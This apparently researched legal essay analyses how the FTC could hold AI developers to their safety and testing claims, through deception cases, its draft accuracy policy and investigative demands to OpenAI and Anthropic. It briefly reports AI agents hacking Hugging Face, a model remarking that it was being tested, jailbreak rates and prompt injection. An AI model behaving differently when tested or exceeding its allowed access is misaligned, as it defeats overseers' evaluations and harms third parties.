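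Press coverage is weaker evidence because a journalist's summary is not the developer's statement. The FTC would have to connect the two, for example with a press release or an interview in which an executive made the same promise, and then show that customers saw it. News can affect which chatbot people use. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and by the end of the month the Claude app had reached the top of Apple's US download chart. That suggests some consumers choose a chatbot partly for its maker's principles, although these principles concerned military use, not testing.

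A developer would look for evidence that customers did not act as though the promise mattered. Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to hold back inadequately safeguarded models in the same month. If hardly anyone cancelled, Anthropic could argue, as Wright did about Nomi, that the pledge had never mattered to customers. That evidence would be weak, because the Pentagon dispute was bringing in new users at the same time and many subscribers probably never heard about the change. But an example without these problems could seriously weaken the FTC's case.

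Surveys would have to ask what people would do, because nearly everybody says they want AI to be safe. The Nomi majority cited a survey of this kind, in which 44% of respondents said they'd be less likely to shop at a store that tracked their phones. A better design would show one group of potential subscribers a sales page with the testing promise and another group the same page with the truth instead of the promise, then compare the rates at which they would sign up. If the rates were the same, the FTC would do well to base its case on a different claim.

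Wright also objected that punishing Nomi for a minor failure would lead other companies to promise less, since Nomi had no legal duty to offer an opt-out or even to publish a privacy policy. His fellow dissenter, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen, accused the majority of applying "de facto strict liability" to a company that had offered more than the law required. The majority doubted that earlier cases had discouraged truthful promises. There is a real risk that AI developers would also promise less, but it is smaller than it was because California now requires the largest of them to publish a framework.

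### The FTC's draft policy on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC took a much broader view of what AI companies promise their customers. An executive order of December 2025 had directed it to explain how Section 5 applies when a state law requires changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. TechFreedom, a technology think tank, urged the agency to take public comment before issuing anything (*Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments*, 2026). The FTC (2026) did so, voting 2-0 to seek comments on its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), dated 1 July.

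According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the Commission believes AI companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to do what users ask as accurately as technology and resources allow. A company would break that promise if it secretly trained its model to pursue some other objective, such as correcting what the company sees as historical injustices. Ordinary hallucinations, where a model makes things up because the technology is imperfect, would not break it. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the draft policy statement treats such secret training as material because people may pay for a product that doesn't work as advertised and rely on answers that are worse by design.

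The FTC inferred the promise partly from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket", which Sayyed considers puffery. He argues that the FTC should have tested how consumers understood each company's marketing, instead of inferring one promise for the whole industry.

The draft's main statistic is that over 90% of the time, consumers accept AI outputs without checking the facts. Steptoe notes that the figure came from an AI developer, and Sayyed traces it to a *Forbes* article about Anthropic's users. The figure may be evidence that people rely on chatbots, but Sayyed points out that it doesn't show what they think the developer trained the chatbot to do. Someone who never checks an answer might still assume that the chatbot balances accuracy against safety and the law.

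The comment period closed on 31 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then listed the FTC as processing the comments, and in late August the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still carried only the proposed version. Even a final version would only tell companies how the FTC reads Section 5 and would not bind a court.

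If the FTC applied the same reasoning to safety, it could make a case from very little text. The draft quotes Anthropic's marketing, which describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". If "Meet your thinking partner" implies a promise about how a company trains its model, "safe" surely implies one about safety training, and perhaps one about the tests the company describes elsewhere. The draft also says a disclosure in the terms of service may not correct the overall impression.

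But such a case would invite all of Sayyed's objections to the draft. The FTC would be safer basing its case on an express claim about testing, which doesn't depend on the draft. The draft is more useful as a sign that the present Commission thinks a company can deceive consumers about how it trains its models.

### Whether safety training is undisclosed steering

Read literally, the draft could also be used against safety training. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, so a user who asks how to grow a dangerous virus does not get the answer that best serves their objective. Sayyed argues that an undisclosed safety refusal steers a consumer away from an objective in the same formal sense as an undisclosed political goal does.

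The Commission recognised part of this problem in a footnote to the draft, which exempts refusals to produce unprotected content and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed criticises the footnote for containing no deception analysis. "Unprotected" presumably means speech outside the First Amendment, such as child sexual abuse material, but safety training covers much more. For example, much of the virology that a cautious model refuses to explain is in textbooks and legal to publish.

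An ordinary refusal is still hard to call deceptive because the user can see it. Developers also publish rules about what their models will not do, and under the draft, AI systems can legitimately pursue several goals at once. A reasonable consumer who has used a chatbot for a few days knows that it refuses some requests.

Hidden safety measures are harder to defend. A developer could train a model to give deliberately vague or incomplete answers to risky questions, or could pass those questions to a different model, without telling the user. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to another model, and subscribers complained that they could not easily tell when it happened. OpenAI had announced the plan in a blog post, but under the draft, disclosures should be prominent enough to change what users expect. A short notice in the conversation would probably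 be enough, and it would not have to reveal anything that would help someone get around the safeguard.

A developer could therefore face complaints that it did less safety work than it promised and that it did more than it disclosed. These complaints are compatible because both depend on what the company told its customers. The draft would not require a developer to remove its safeguards, although a cautious legal department might prefer removing them to explaining them.

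### The free-speech objection

Most of the comments described here argued that the FTC was trying to control what AI systems say. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), filed by those two digital rights groups and EFF, asked the agency to withdraw the draft. The groups argued that a developer makes editorial choices when it selects training data and shapes a model's behaviour. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. They asked readers to imagine an agency announcing that newspapers had implicitly promised accuracy, and that any newspaper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer.

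That comparison is a strong argument against the part of the draft that would have officials decide whether an answer is distorted. The draft's examples add to the problem because they all concern left-wing aims. Sayyed, whose comment TechFreedom published, thought this selectivity made it look as though the FTC was supervising viewpoints. He was more cautious than the three groups about *Moody*, which did not decide whether AI training is protected. Justice Barrett's concurrence treated the use of AI as an open question.

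In its comment on the draft, ICLE compared chatbots to search engines, whose results several courts have treated as protected speech. It also doubted that anyone had been deceived, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others warn users that outputs may be wrong, and none of the policies it examined promised perfect accuracy or neutrality. Users who dislike one chatbot's answers can switch to another.

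Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect, rather than editorial judgment itself. That reply works if a company has told customers something false about its product, but it is weaker if the FTC has inferred the only promise and can show a breach only by examining the model's opinions.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, argued in its comment, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people rely on them for financial, legal and medical help.

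The critics also left room for a case about a broken safety promise. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accepted that the FTC has ample authority over AI companies' marketing and security claims. ICLE wrote that the Commission may investigate whether providers honour their "concrete representations". Sayyed saw no difficulty in applying ordinary deception law to a company's express claims when they can be proved false. If a developer says that outside experts tested a model and they did not, the FTC can prove the claim false from contracts and test records, without judging the model's output.

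### When a safety document is commercial speech

A First Amendment question separate from the argument over outputs is whether a safety framework is an advertisement or a company's contribution to a debate about AI policy. The distinction matters because the government can punish misleading commercial speech, but false statements on public issues usually have much stronger protection.

The leading case is *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), in which a condom maker wanted to mail the public pamphlets about condoms and venereal disease. The Supreme Court held that the pamphlets were commercial speech even though they discussed important public issues. It relied on three features: they were advertisements, they referred to a specific product, and the company had an economic motive. No single feature was enough by itself, but the Court did not require all three in every case.

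A product page that promises outside testing is an advertisement, describes a specific product, and has a commercial purpose. A system card is not in the form of an advertisement, but it describes a specific product and usually comes out the day that product goes on sale. A safety framework is harder to classify because it looks like a policy document, mostly discusses models that do not exist yet, and may be a sincere attempt to influence governments. The developer's commercial interest in looking responsible would not be enough to make the framework commercial speech.

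*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) would help the FTC more. Critics had accused Nike of using sweatshops, and Nike defended its factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. California's Supreme Court held 4–3 that these statements could be commercial speech. The court reasoned that Nike was a commercial speaker, addressing actual or potential customers and making factual claims about its own operations to maintain sales.

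Like Nike's statements in *Kasky*, a safety framework makes factual claims about a company's operations, and some of the governments that read it also buy AI. But *Kasky* is a state court's decision, so federal courts do not have to follow it. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, and Nike then settled.

The FTC has its own test for commercial speech, which uses the factors from *R.J. Reynolds* (1988), according to its policy on disguised advertisements (FTC, 2016). That case concerned a newspaper advertisement, written like an essay, in which the tobacco company disputed the evidence linking smoking to heart disease. The advertisement did not promote a particular brand, but the FTC held that it could be commercial speech, partly because it discussed the health effects of the company's product. A developer's essay on why its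 models are safe might qualify on similar grounds, although Reynolds paid newspapers to print its essay and developers mostly publish theirs on their own websites.

*POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015) involved speech that was clearly commercial. POM's advertisements cited medical studies to suggest that its pomegranate juice could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding of deception and held that the First Amendment did not protect misleading advertisements, even if they cited research. A developer that put misleading test results from a system card into its advertising would probably get no more protection. But the court found it excessive for the FTC's order to require two randomised trials behind every disease claim, because the agency had not justified asking for more than one.

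If a court ruled that a safety framework was not commercial speech, the FTC would need something closer to proof of fraud, including evidence that the company knew its statement was false. The agency could avoid most of that risk by basing the charge on a sales page or a statement to business customers and using the framework only as evidence. For example, a framework that defines "external testing" as several weeks of work by independent experts would help show what the company meant when it used the same words to sell subscriptions.

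## Proving the claim false or unsupported: the FTC's AI cases

Once the FTC has identified a specific claim that mattered to consumers, it can win by proving either that the claim was false or that the company lacked substantiation, meaning a reasonable basis for the claim, when making it. The FTC has used both approaches against sellers of AI products, and most of those sellers settled.

### Two ways to win

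In its 1984 *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation*, the FTC said that a company making an objective claim also implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. Suppose a developer advertises that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, but has never measured the rate. The advertisement is deceptive even if the true rate is 99%. Later tests might persuade the FTC not to sue, but they can't replace the evidence the developer should have had before advertising.

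For an AI system, lack of substantiation is usually easier to prove than falsity. To prove a safety claim false, the FTC might have to run its own tests on a model that the developer has since changed or withdrawn. To prove it unsubstantiated, the FTC needs the developer's test records from the time of the claim and an expert who can explain why they fall short. In *FTC v. QT* (2006), a case about bracelets that supposedly relieved pain, a federal court in Illinois required the company to identify the evidence it had relied on, and the FTC then had to prove that evidence inadequate.

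How much evidence a company needs depends on factors that the Commission set out in *Pfizer* (1972). Pfizer had advertised that its sunburn ointment, Un-Burn, anaesthetised nerves in the skin, although it had not run well-controlled studies to check. The Commission dismissed the case against Pfizer but kept the test, which considers:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
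- the benefits if the claim is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

Several of these factors would lead the FTC to expect a lot of evidence from a large AI developer. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers could have terrible consequences, and a company that spends billions of dollars training models can afford to test them. The last factor is more helpful to the developer, because experts disagree about how to show that a model is safe.

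The Pfizer factors matter less if the company states what evidence it has. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have at least the tests it describes. A developer that advertises four weeks of testing by outside experts therefore needs four weeks of outside testing, even if two weeks would have been a reasonable basis for a vaguer claim.

### Operation AI Comply

The FTC (2024) announced Operation AI Comply in September, describing five cases against companies that had used AI hype or sold AI tools in deceptive or unfair ways. The best known was against DoNotPay, which charged subscribers $36 every two months for what it called "the world's first robot lawyer".

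The FTC alleged in its *Complaint* that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed like a human lawyer and had not employed any lawyers to check its legal documents. A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault could enter only a short phrase about what had happened, and the service then produced a half-page letter demanding money. DoNotPay's website also displayed praise attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young people.

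The complaint had two counts. In the first, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay's claim to operate like a human lawyer was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so it could have won by showing that nobody had tested the claim. The second count alleged only that other claims were false. DoNotPay had advertised that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, which it could not do. It had also advertised documents, such as residential leases, that were not available at the time.

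The FTC also described a broken promise in its complaint against DoNotPay. In January 2022 the company's chief executive had promised the State Bar of California, which regulates lawyers there, that DoNotPay would stop calling its service a robot lawyer, but the company continued to do so. The FTC did not charge this as a separate deception, and both counts concerned what DoNotPay had told customers. If an AI developer broke a promise to a government, the FTC might likewise mention the promise as background and base its charge on the developer's advertising.

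The final order, approved 5–0 in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, according to the FTC. It also bars the company from claiming to perform like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman later that month, voted for the order. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he had welcomed the case as a way to hold AI companies to the same standard of honesty as everyone else.

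Three of the other cases were about online shops, supposedly powered by AI, that promoters sold as investments. Ascend Ecom promised that its shops were "risk free". The FTC put customers' losses at $25 million or more (SiliconANGLE, 2024) and alleged that "virtually none" of the customers had earned the advertised income (Mintz, 2024). Ascend also allegedly refused to honour its money-back guarantee and threatened customers to stop them from publishing truthful reviews (National Law Review).

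Ecommerce Empire Builders charged up to $35,000 for a shop and invited customers to "start a million-dollar business today", allegedly without evidence for its claims. Federal courts temporarily halted both schemes early in the litigation. The FTC had already sued FBA Machine in June 2024, alleging that it had guaranteed customers an income and cost them more than $15.9 million. The defendants were a group of New Jersey companies and their owners, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024).

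These three cases are of limited use as precedents for AI safety. Bank records can show that customers did not earn what a promoter promised, but no comparable record shows whether a model is safe. The FTC also relied on the Business Opportunity Rule, which requires sellers to support their claims about earnings, and on a law protecting customers' right to post reviews. Neither would help the FTC against an AI developer that had exaggerated its safety testing.

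### Rytr and the means of deception

The fifth case, against Rytr, was the only one of the group to divide the Commission. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 functions, one of which drafted customer reviews from a few words. When a user entered "dog shampoo", for example, it produced a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less. The FTC alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews.

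The FTC's case against Rytr relied on a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company that supplies others with the means to deceive consumers violates Section 5 itself. The FTC did not accuse Rytr of making false claims about its own product. The doctrine comes from *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a manufacturer had falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody, since the shops it supplied knew the labels were false. The Supreme Court held it responsible because it had given the shops the means to deceive their customers.

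The FTC also charged Rytr with unfairness for offering a service likely to fill the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled without having to pay anything, but it agreed never to sell a service for generating customer reviews. Ferguson and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, voted against the complaint and the settlement.

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted the doctrine but argued that the majority had stretched it too far. In his view, it traditionally covered products with no real use except deception, and misleading marketing material that sellers pass on to consumers. Rytr's tool could help an honest customer write an honest review. If selling a product that could be used dishonestly were enough to break the law, he wrote, the makers of pencils and word processors would be breaking it too. He compared the tool to the Betamax video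 recorder. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that selling the recorder did not violate copyright law because it had substantial lawful uses.

Ferguson thought the maker of a product with both honest and dishonest uses could be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use it to deceive. In *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), a court held a clockmaker liable for licensing its famous name to a business that it knew was misleading customers. Ferguson also warned that the case against Rytr threatened free speech, since Rytr's product helped people write.

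*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) focused on unfairness. Holyoak argued that the injury to consumers was speculative because the FTC had not alleged that anyone had posted a draft from Rytr. She also thought the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. For example, a draft review of a dog shampoo that mentioned shedding might remind the owner that the shampoo had made shedding worse, which would make the finished review more useful. More generally, she objected to using settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject.

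The dissenters were right that the complaint had a large gap, but it is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to generate 10,000 reviews. If the FTC had traced a few of those reviews to real shopping sites and shown that Rytr had noticed, the case would have met Ferguson's own test.

By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman and the Commission had only one other member, Mark Meador. In July 2025 the White House had directed the FTC, in its AI Action Plan, to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the Rytr order was the first the FTC set aside under the plan. Rytr consented to setting it aside, so nobody in the proceeding argued for keeping it.

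In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners largely adopted the dissents. They described three situations in which the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine may apply:

1. A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
2. The product is inherently deceptive.
3. The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to violate Section 5.

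They found that the Rytr complaint fit none of them. The unfairness charge also failed, because the FTC had not shown a likely injury or properly weighed the benefits.

A developer whose chatbot helps a stranger write fraudulent emails could now cite this decision in its defence. Developers face a greater risk when they supply false claims for other businesses to pass on. Many businesses build products on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and they may repeat the developer's safety claims to their customers. If the developer had supplied a false claim about testing for that purpose, the FTC could pursue it under the doctrine even though the developer never dealt with those customers. The commissioners also wrote that the FTC would keep acting against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example.

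### Weapons, faces and AI-written text

Three other cases are closer to AI safety because the companies had made claims about reliability, bias or testing.

Evolv sold scanners that supposedly used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. More than 800 American schools had them. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed the scanners would detect all weapons and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. But in October 2022 the scanners reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. When school officials made the scanners more sensitive, the false alarm rate reached 50%. NBC Chicago found that a school district in Illinois had spent more than $2.5 million on scanners that detected five knives but repeatedly flagged laptops as weapons.

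The second charge against Evolv is the closest precedent for a case about AI safety testing. Evolv had advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's concurring statement on Evolv (2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment behind the report and worked with the centre to remove negative findings. Evolv had also sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. A longer, non-public version of the report put the detection rate for knives at 58%, according to NBC Chicago.

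The FTC could bring much the same charge against an AI developer that advertised "independent" testing after choosing the questions and editing the results. It would not have to show that the model was dangerous. Developers and outside testers have to cooperate to some extent, since the testers need access to the model and the developer may have to remove security details before publication. But removing an embarrassing result goes beyond that necessary cooperation, especially if the developer then calls the report independent.

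The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) forbids Evolv from making claims about its products, including about "testing, or the results of any testing", without competent and reliable evidence. The order imposed no fine but allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. It excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying from this option, presumably because they had been able to judge the scanners for themselves. The FTC might likewise be less sympathetic to a bank that had run its own tests on a model before buying access.

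IntelliVision, which made facial recognition software for home security systems, claimed that its software had "zero gender or racial bias", but the software's error rates differed substantially by sex and race. The company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of those images. IntelliVision also claimed to have one of the highest accuracy rates in the world. According to Ferguson's concurring statement on IntelliVision (2024), its software was not among the top hundred algorithms tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency that compares such software.

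The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim that a photo or video could not fool the software. This claim is similar to saying that nobody can trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. A few successful tests would not support such an absolute claim, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

IntelliVision settled without paying anything. The final order, which the FTC approved 5–0, bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing. The order lasts 20 years and requires the company to keep records of its tests, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025).

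Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, which it advertised as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model behind the tool was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing material. On AI-generated text that was not academic, the tool was about 53% accurate, little better than chance.

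Workado did not have to pay anything either, but it must now publish a description of its evidence within a day of making any claim about how well its detector works. The Commission approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Ferguson was chairman by then, so the change of administration had not ended cases of this kind.

Two other cases from 2025 followed a similar pattern. In January the FTC announced that accessiBe had agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a published standard for making websites usable by disabled people. In August the agency sued Air AI, which sold businesses software that it claimed could replace their sales staff. The FTC alleged that some customers lost as much as $250,000.

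### Which safety claims are similar

In most of these cases, the FTC relied on an express claim about a product the company sold, and could check the claim against a test, a record or the product itself. Customers had also bought the product largely for the claimed ability. A school that buys a weapons scanner wants it to find weapons, so the FTC had no trouble showing that the claim was material.

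The most similar safety claims are about how a model behaves when customers use it. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a set of filters had cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. Because Anthropic described the tests, an investigator could compare the figures with its records. A developer that used such a result to advertise that its chatbot "blocks 95% of attacks" would risk repeating Workado's mistake, because real attackers might use methods that the tests did not include.

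A developer's claims about who tested its model resemble Evolv's, and its claims about how it trained the model resemble IntelliVision's. A promise to pause development if a model becomes too dangerous has no close equivalent among the AI cases, and none of those cases depended on a document that few customers had read. The FTC's record therefore supports a case over a sales page that makes a false statement about testing much better than one over a broken promise in a safety framework.

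Even the closest cases are weak authority in court because, like most of the privacy cases, they ended in settlements.

### What "rigorously tested" would mean

Developers often use phrases such as "rigorously tested", which sound factual but have no fixed meaning. Ferguson dealt with a similar problem in his statement on IntelliVision. He declined to define "bias", since people disagree about its meaning for philosophical and political reasons. But IntelliVision had chosen the word without defining it, so in his view the company needed evidence for every interpretation a reasonable consumer might have. One such interpretation was that the software had equal error rates for men and women, which it did not.

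A customer could reasonably take "rigorously tested" to mean that the developer had run demanding tests on the version it was selling. Many would also assume that the model had done well. The phrase would still be literally true if the results were terrible, but few people would expect a company to advertise such tests. By Ferguson's reasoning, the developer would need evidence for both interpretations.

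The developer would probably reply that "rigorously" is puffery. IntelliVision had promised "zero" bias, whereas there is no agreed number of hours or questions that makes a test rigorous. A court might agree, but "tested" would still be a statement of fact. The developer's safety framework could also make "rigorously" more precise, for example by requiring three weeks of testing by specialists.

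Without such a document, the FTC would have to ask what experts accept. The Evolv order defines competent and reliable evidence partly by whether its methods are "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results". That definition works well for metal detectors, but methods for testing the most capable AI models are still unsettled. Testers may miss a dangerous ability that a more persistent user would find. A model can also behave differently if it detects a test, and Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output sometimes included remarks that it was being tested.

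This uncertainty would help a developer that had run serious tests, because the FTC would have to prove those tests inadequate, which is difficult if respected experts disagree. But it would not help a developer that had claimed too much, because if nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is safe, no company has a reasonable basis for advertising its model as "proven safe".

The FTC would do best to look for failures that almost any expert would recognise. A developer might have tested an early version of a model and then trained it further before release, or dropped test questions the model answered badly. An expert witness could explain why that was not rigorous testing without defining rigorous testing exactly.

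A careful developer could avoid much of this argument by describing its tests instead of praising them. It could say, for example, that outside testers made 2,000 attempts to get instructions for a chemical weapon and that three succeeded. Its records would then be enough to support the claim. But it would still have to include any facts that changed the meaning of the result. If its staff had found that the model behaved more carefully when it detected signs of a test, publishing the figure without mentioning that could be deceptive.

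## Getting the evidence: the demands sent to OpenAI and Anthropic

System cards are public, but the company that publishes one holds nearly all the records that would prove it wrong. To find out whether a test happened as described, the FTC needs the developer's logs, contracts and emails, which it can compel the company to produce with a civil investigative demand (CID). The FTC sent one to OpenAI in 2023, and new ones to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026.

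### How a civil investigative demand works

Before FTC staff can issue a civil investigative demand (CID), the Commission must pass a resolution authorising compulsory demands, either in one investigation or in a category of investigations, and a commissioner must then sign the CID. In November 2023 the Commission passed a ten-year resolution covering products and services that use AI or claim to. Staff who want records from an AI developer can therefore usually rely on an existing resolution.

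The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and name the law it may violate, but the description can be very broad. At this stage the FTC doesn't need the "reason to believe" required for a complaint. A CID can require written answers, which are especially useful against an AI developer because the FTC can make the company list every model it released and the date it finished testing each one, even if the company has to create that list.

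The company's lawyers must confer with FTC staff within 14 days of receiving the demand. The two sides typically negotiate over whose emails the company will search, which years the search will cover and what the company will hand over first. A large developer may have millions of test transcripts, so the staff also have reason to narrow the request.

If the company and FTC staff can't agree, the company normally has 20 days from receiving the demand to petition the Commission, unless staff extend the deadline. It can raise only objections it has already discussed with staff. The petition goes on the public record, which discourages companies from filing if they want to keep the investigation private.

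A company that ignores a CID faces no penalty until a federal court orders it to comply. If it defies that order, the court can hold it in contempt. Judges usually order compliance. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a CID is enforceable if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The Supreme Court wrote in that case that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

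Courts sometimes intervene on a recipient's behalf. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked a CID to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, after finding that the FTC had probably sent it in retaliation for the group's reporting. The FTC appealed. An AI developer that had publicly quarrelled with the administration might make the same argument, but it would need evidence of the agency's motive.

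The FTC keeps its investigations confidential, and the material it collects is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The FTC can share that material with Congress, and with federal and state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. The attorneys general now suing OpenAI could therefore ask for the FTC's evidence. A company that receives a demand from the FTC is free to disclose it, as Anthropic did in its stock-market filing.

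Unlike a CID, a 6(b) order does not have to identify a suspected violation. The FTC has used 6(b) orders to get private information about investment deals from Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Axios' *FTC opens inquiry into Big Tech AI investments* (2024). In 2025, it also used them to question companies about companion chatbots.

### The complaint that came before the 2023 demand

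On 30 March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and to stop further commercial releases of GPT-4. The group argued that the model was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. Much of its evidence came from OpenAI's system card, which described the model's risks.

The complaint was an early attempt to use a developer's safety document against it, but the system card was an awkward basis for a deception charge because OpenAI could answer that it had disclosed the risks there. The deception case would have been stronger if the complaint had contrasted the system card with advertising that left out the same risks.

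The group filed a supplement on 10 July, according to LexBlog, and the FTC's demand became public three days later. Anyone can ask the FTC to investigate a company, but the agency doesn't have to act. The FTC has not said whether this complaint prompted its investigation. A 20-page demand would normally take longer than three days to prepare, so the supplement, at least, is unlikely to have prompted it.

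### What the FTC asked OpenAI in 2023

The public knows about the 2023 demand only because the *Washington Post* obtained a copy and published it, with some redactions, on 13 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the leak but promised to cooperate and wrote that the company was "confident we follow the law" (The National, 2023). The FTC had told OpenAI to suspend routine document destruction and to arrange a call with its lawyers within 14 days.

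In its demand, the FTC asked OpenAI 49 questions and requested 17 classes of documents, according to Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023). It wanted to know whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices related to privacy and data security or to "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm".

On data security, the FTC asked about a March 2023 software bug that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some payment information. It asked for the number of people affected, the types of information exposed and an account of OpenAI's response, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*. It also asked about prompt injection, an attack that uses text to make a model ignore its earlier instructions, and about OpenAI's oversight of outside businesses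 that built products on its models.

The questions about reputational harm concerned false statements about real people. That spring, for example, ChatGPT had generated a false sexual harassment allegation against an American law professor. The FTC asked how OpenAI tested for such statements and handled complaints about them, and whether it treated public figures differently. These questions suit an unfairness case better than a deception case, because the professor could be harmed without using ChatGPT or believing anything OpenAI had promised.

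Other questions were much closer to safety claims. According to Mintz, the FTC asked what procedures OpenAI followed to assess the safety of its products before launch. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reports that the FTC also asked for complaints about "safety challenges", a term from the GPT-4 system card that covered risks as different as hallucinations, cyberattacks and the spread of weapons. The firm thought the answers might help the FTC bring a case if they were inconsistent with what OpenAI had told the public.

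For that comparison the FTC also needed the public statements. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that it asked for:

- all advertisements and public statements about what OpenAI's products could do and how accurate they were
- everything OpenAI had published about the products' limitations and risks
- any research into how consumers understood the products
- detailed descriptions of how OpenAI had marketed the products to business customers

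The request for research was particularly well chosen. If OpenAI had surveyed its users on what "safe" meant to them, for example, the FTC could have used the results to show how consumers understood a claim without running its own survey.

Senator Ted Cruz objected to the investigation in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee. He argued that Congress had given the FTC no authority over harms caused by speech, such as disinformation, and accused the agency of making OpenAI "snitch on" users who had found ways around ChatGPT's filters. His argument about speech is somewhat persuasive against the questions on false statements, for much the same reasons that critics later gave against the FTC's draft policy on accuracy, but it is a weak objection to a request for test records.

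The FTC has not announced a complaint, a settlement or a decision to close its 2023 investigation, so the outcome is unknown. ArentFox Schiff notes that many FTC investigations end without action and that the agency only sometimes publishes a closing letter. The investigation may also have ended for political reasons. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which led the FTC to set aside its Rytr order, the White House also told the agency to review investigations begun under the previous administration.

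### The investigation that began in 2026

An FTC spokesperson told CBS News on 30 September 2026 that the agency had opened its new investigation that summer. The *New York Post* had broken the story that morning, quoting an unnamed senior FTC official. According to Constantin (2026) in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*, the official said that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had started the investigation "a few weeks ago", but also that he had started it before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the investigation must have started at least ten weeks before the *Post*'s story.

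If the investigation began before anyone at the FTC knew about the incident, the agency may have first suspected a problem with something else, such as the companies' advertising or their handling of personal data. The FTC has not explained what prompted the investigation.

The agency sent CIDs to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. A spokesperson confirmed this the next day but declined to add anything, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Neither demand is public. The fullest account of their contents, Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), relies on one unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to that person, each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers marketing materials, documents about security incidents and safeguards, and documents detailing the companies'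 privacy policies.

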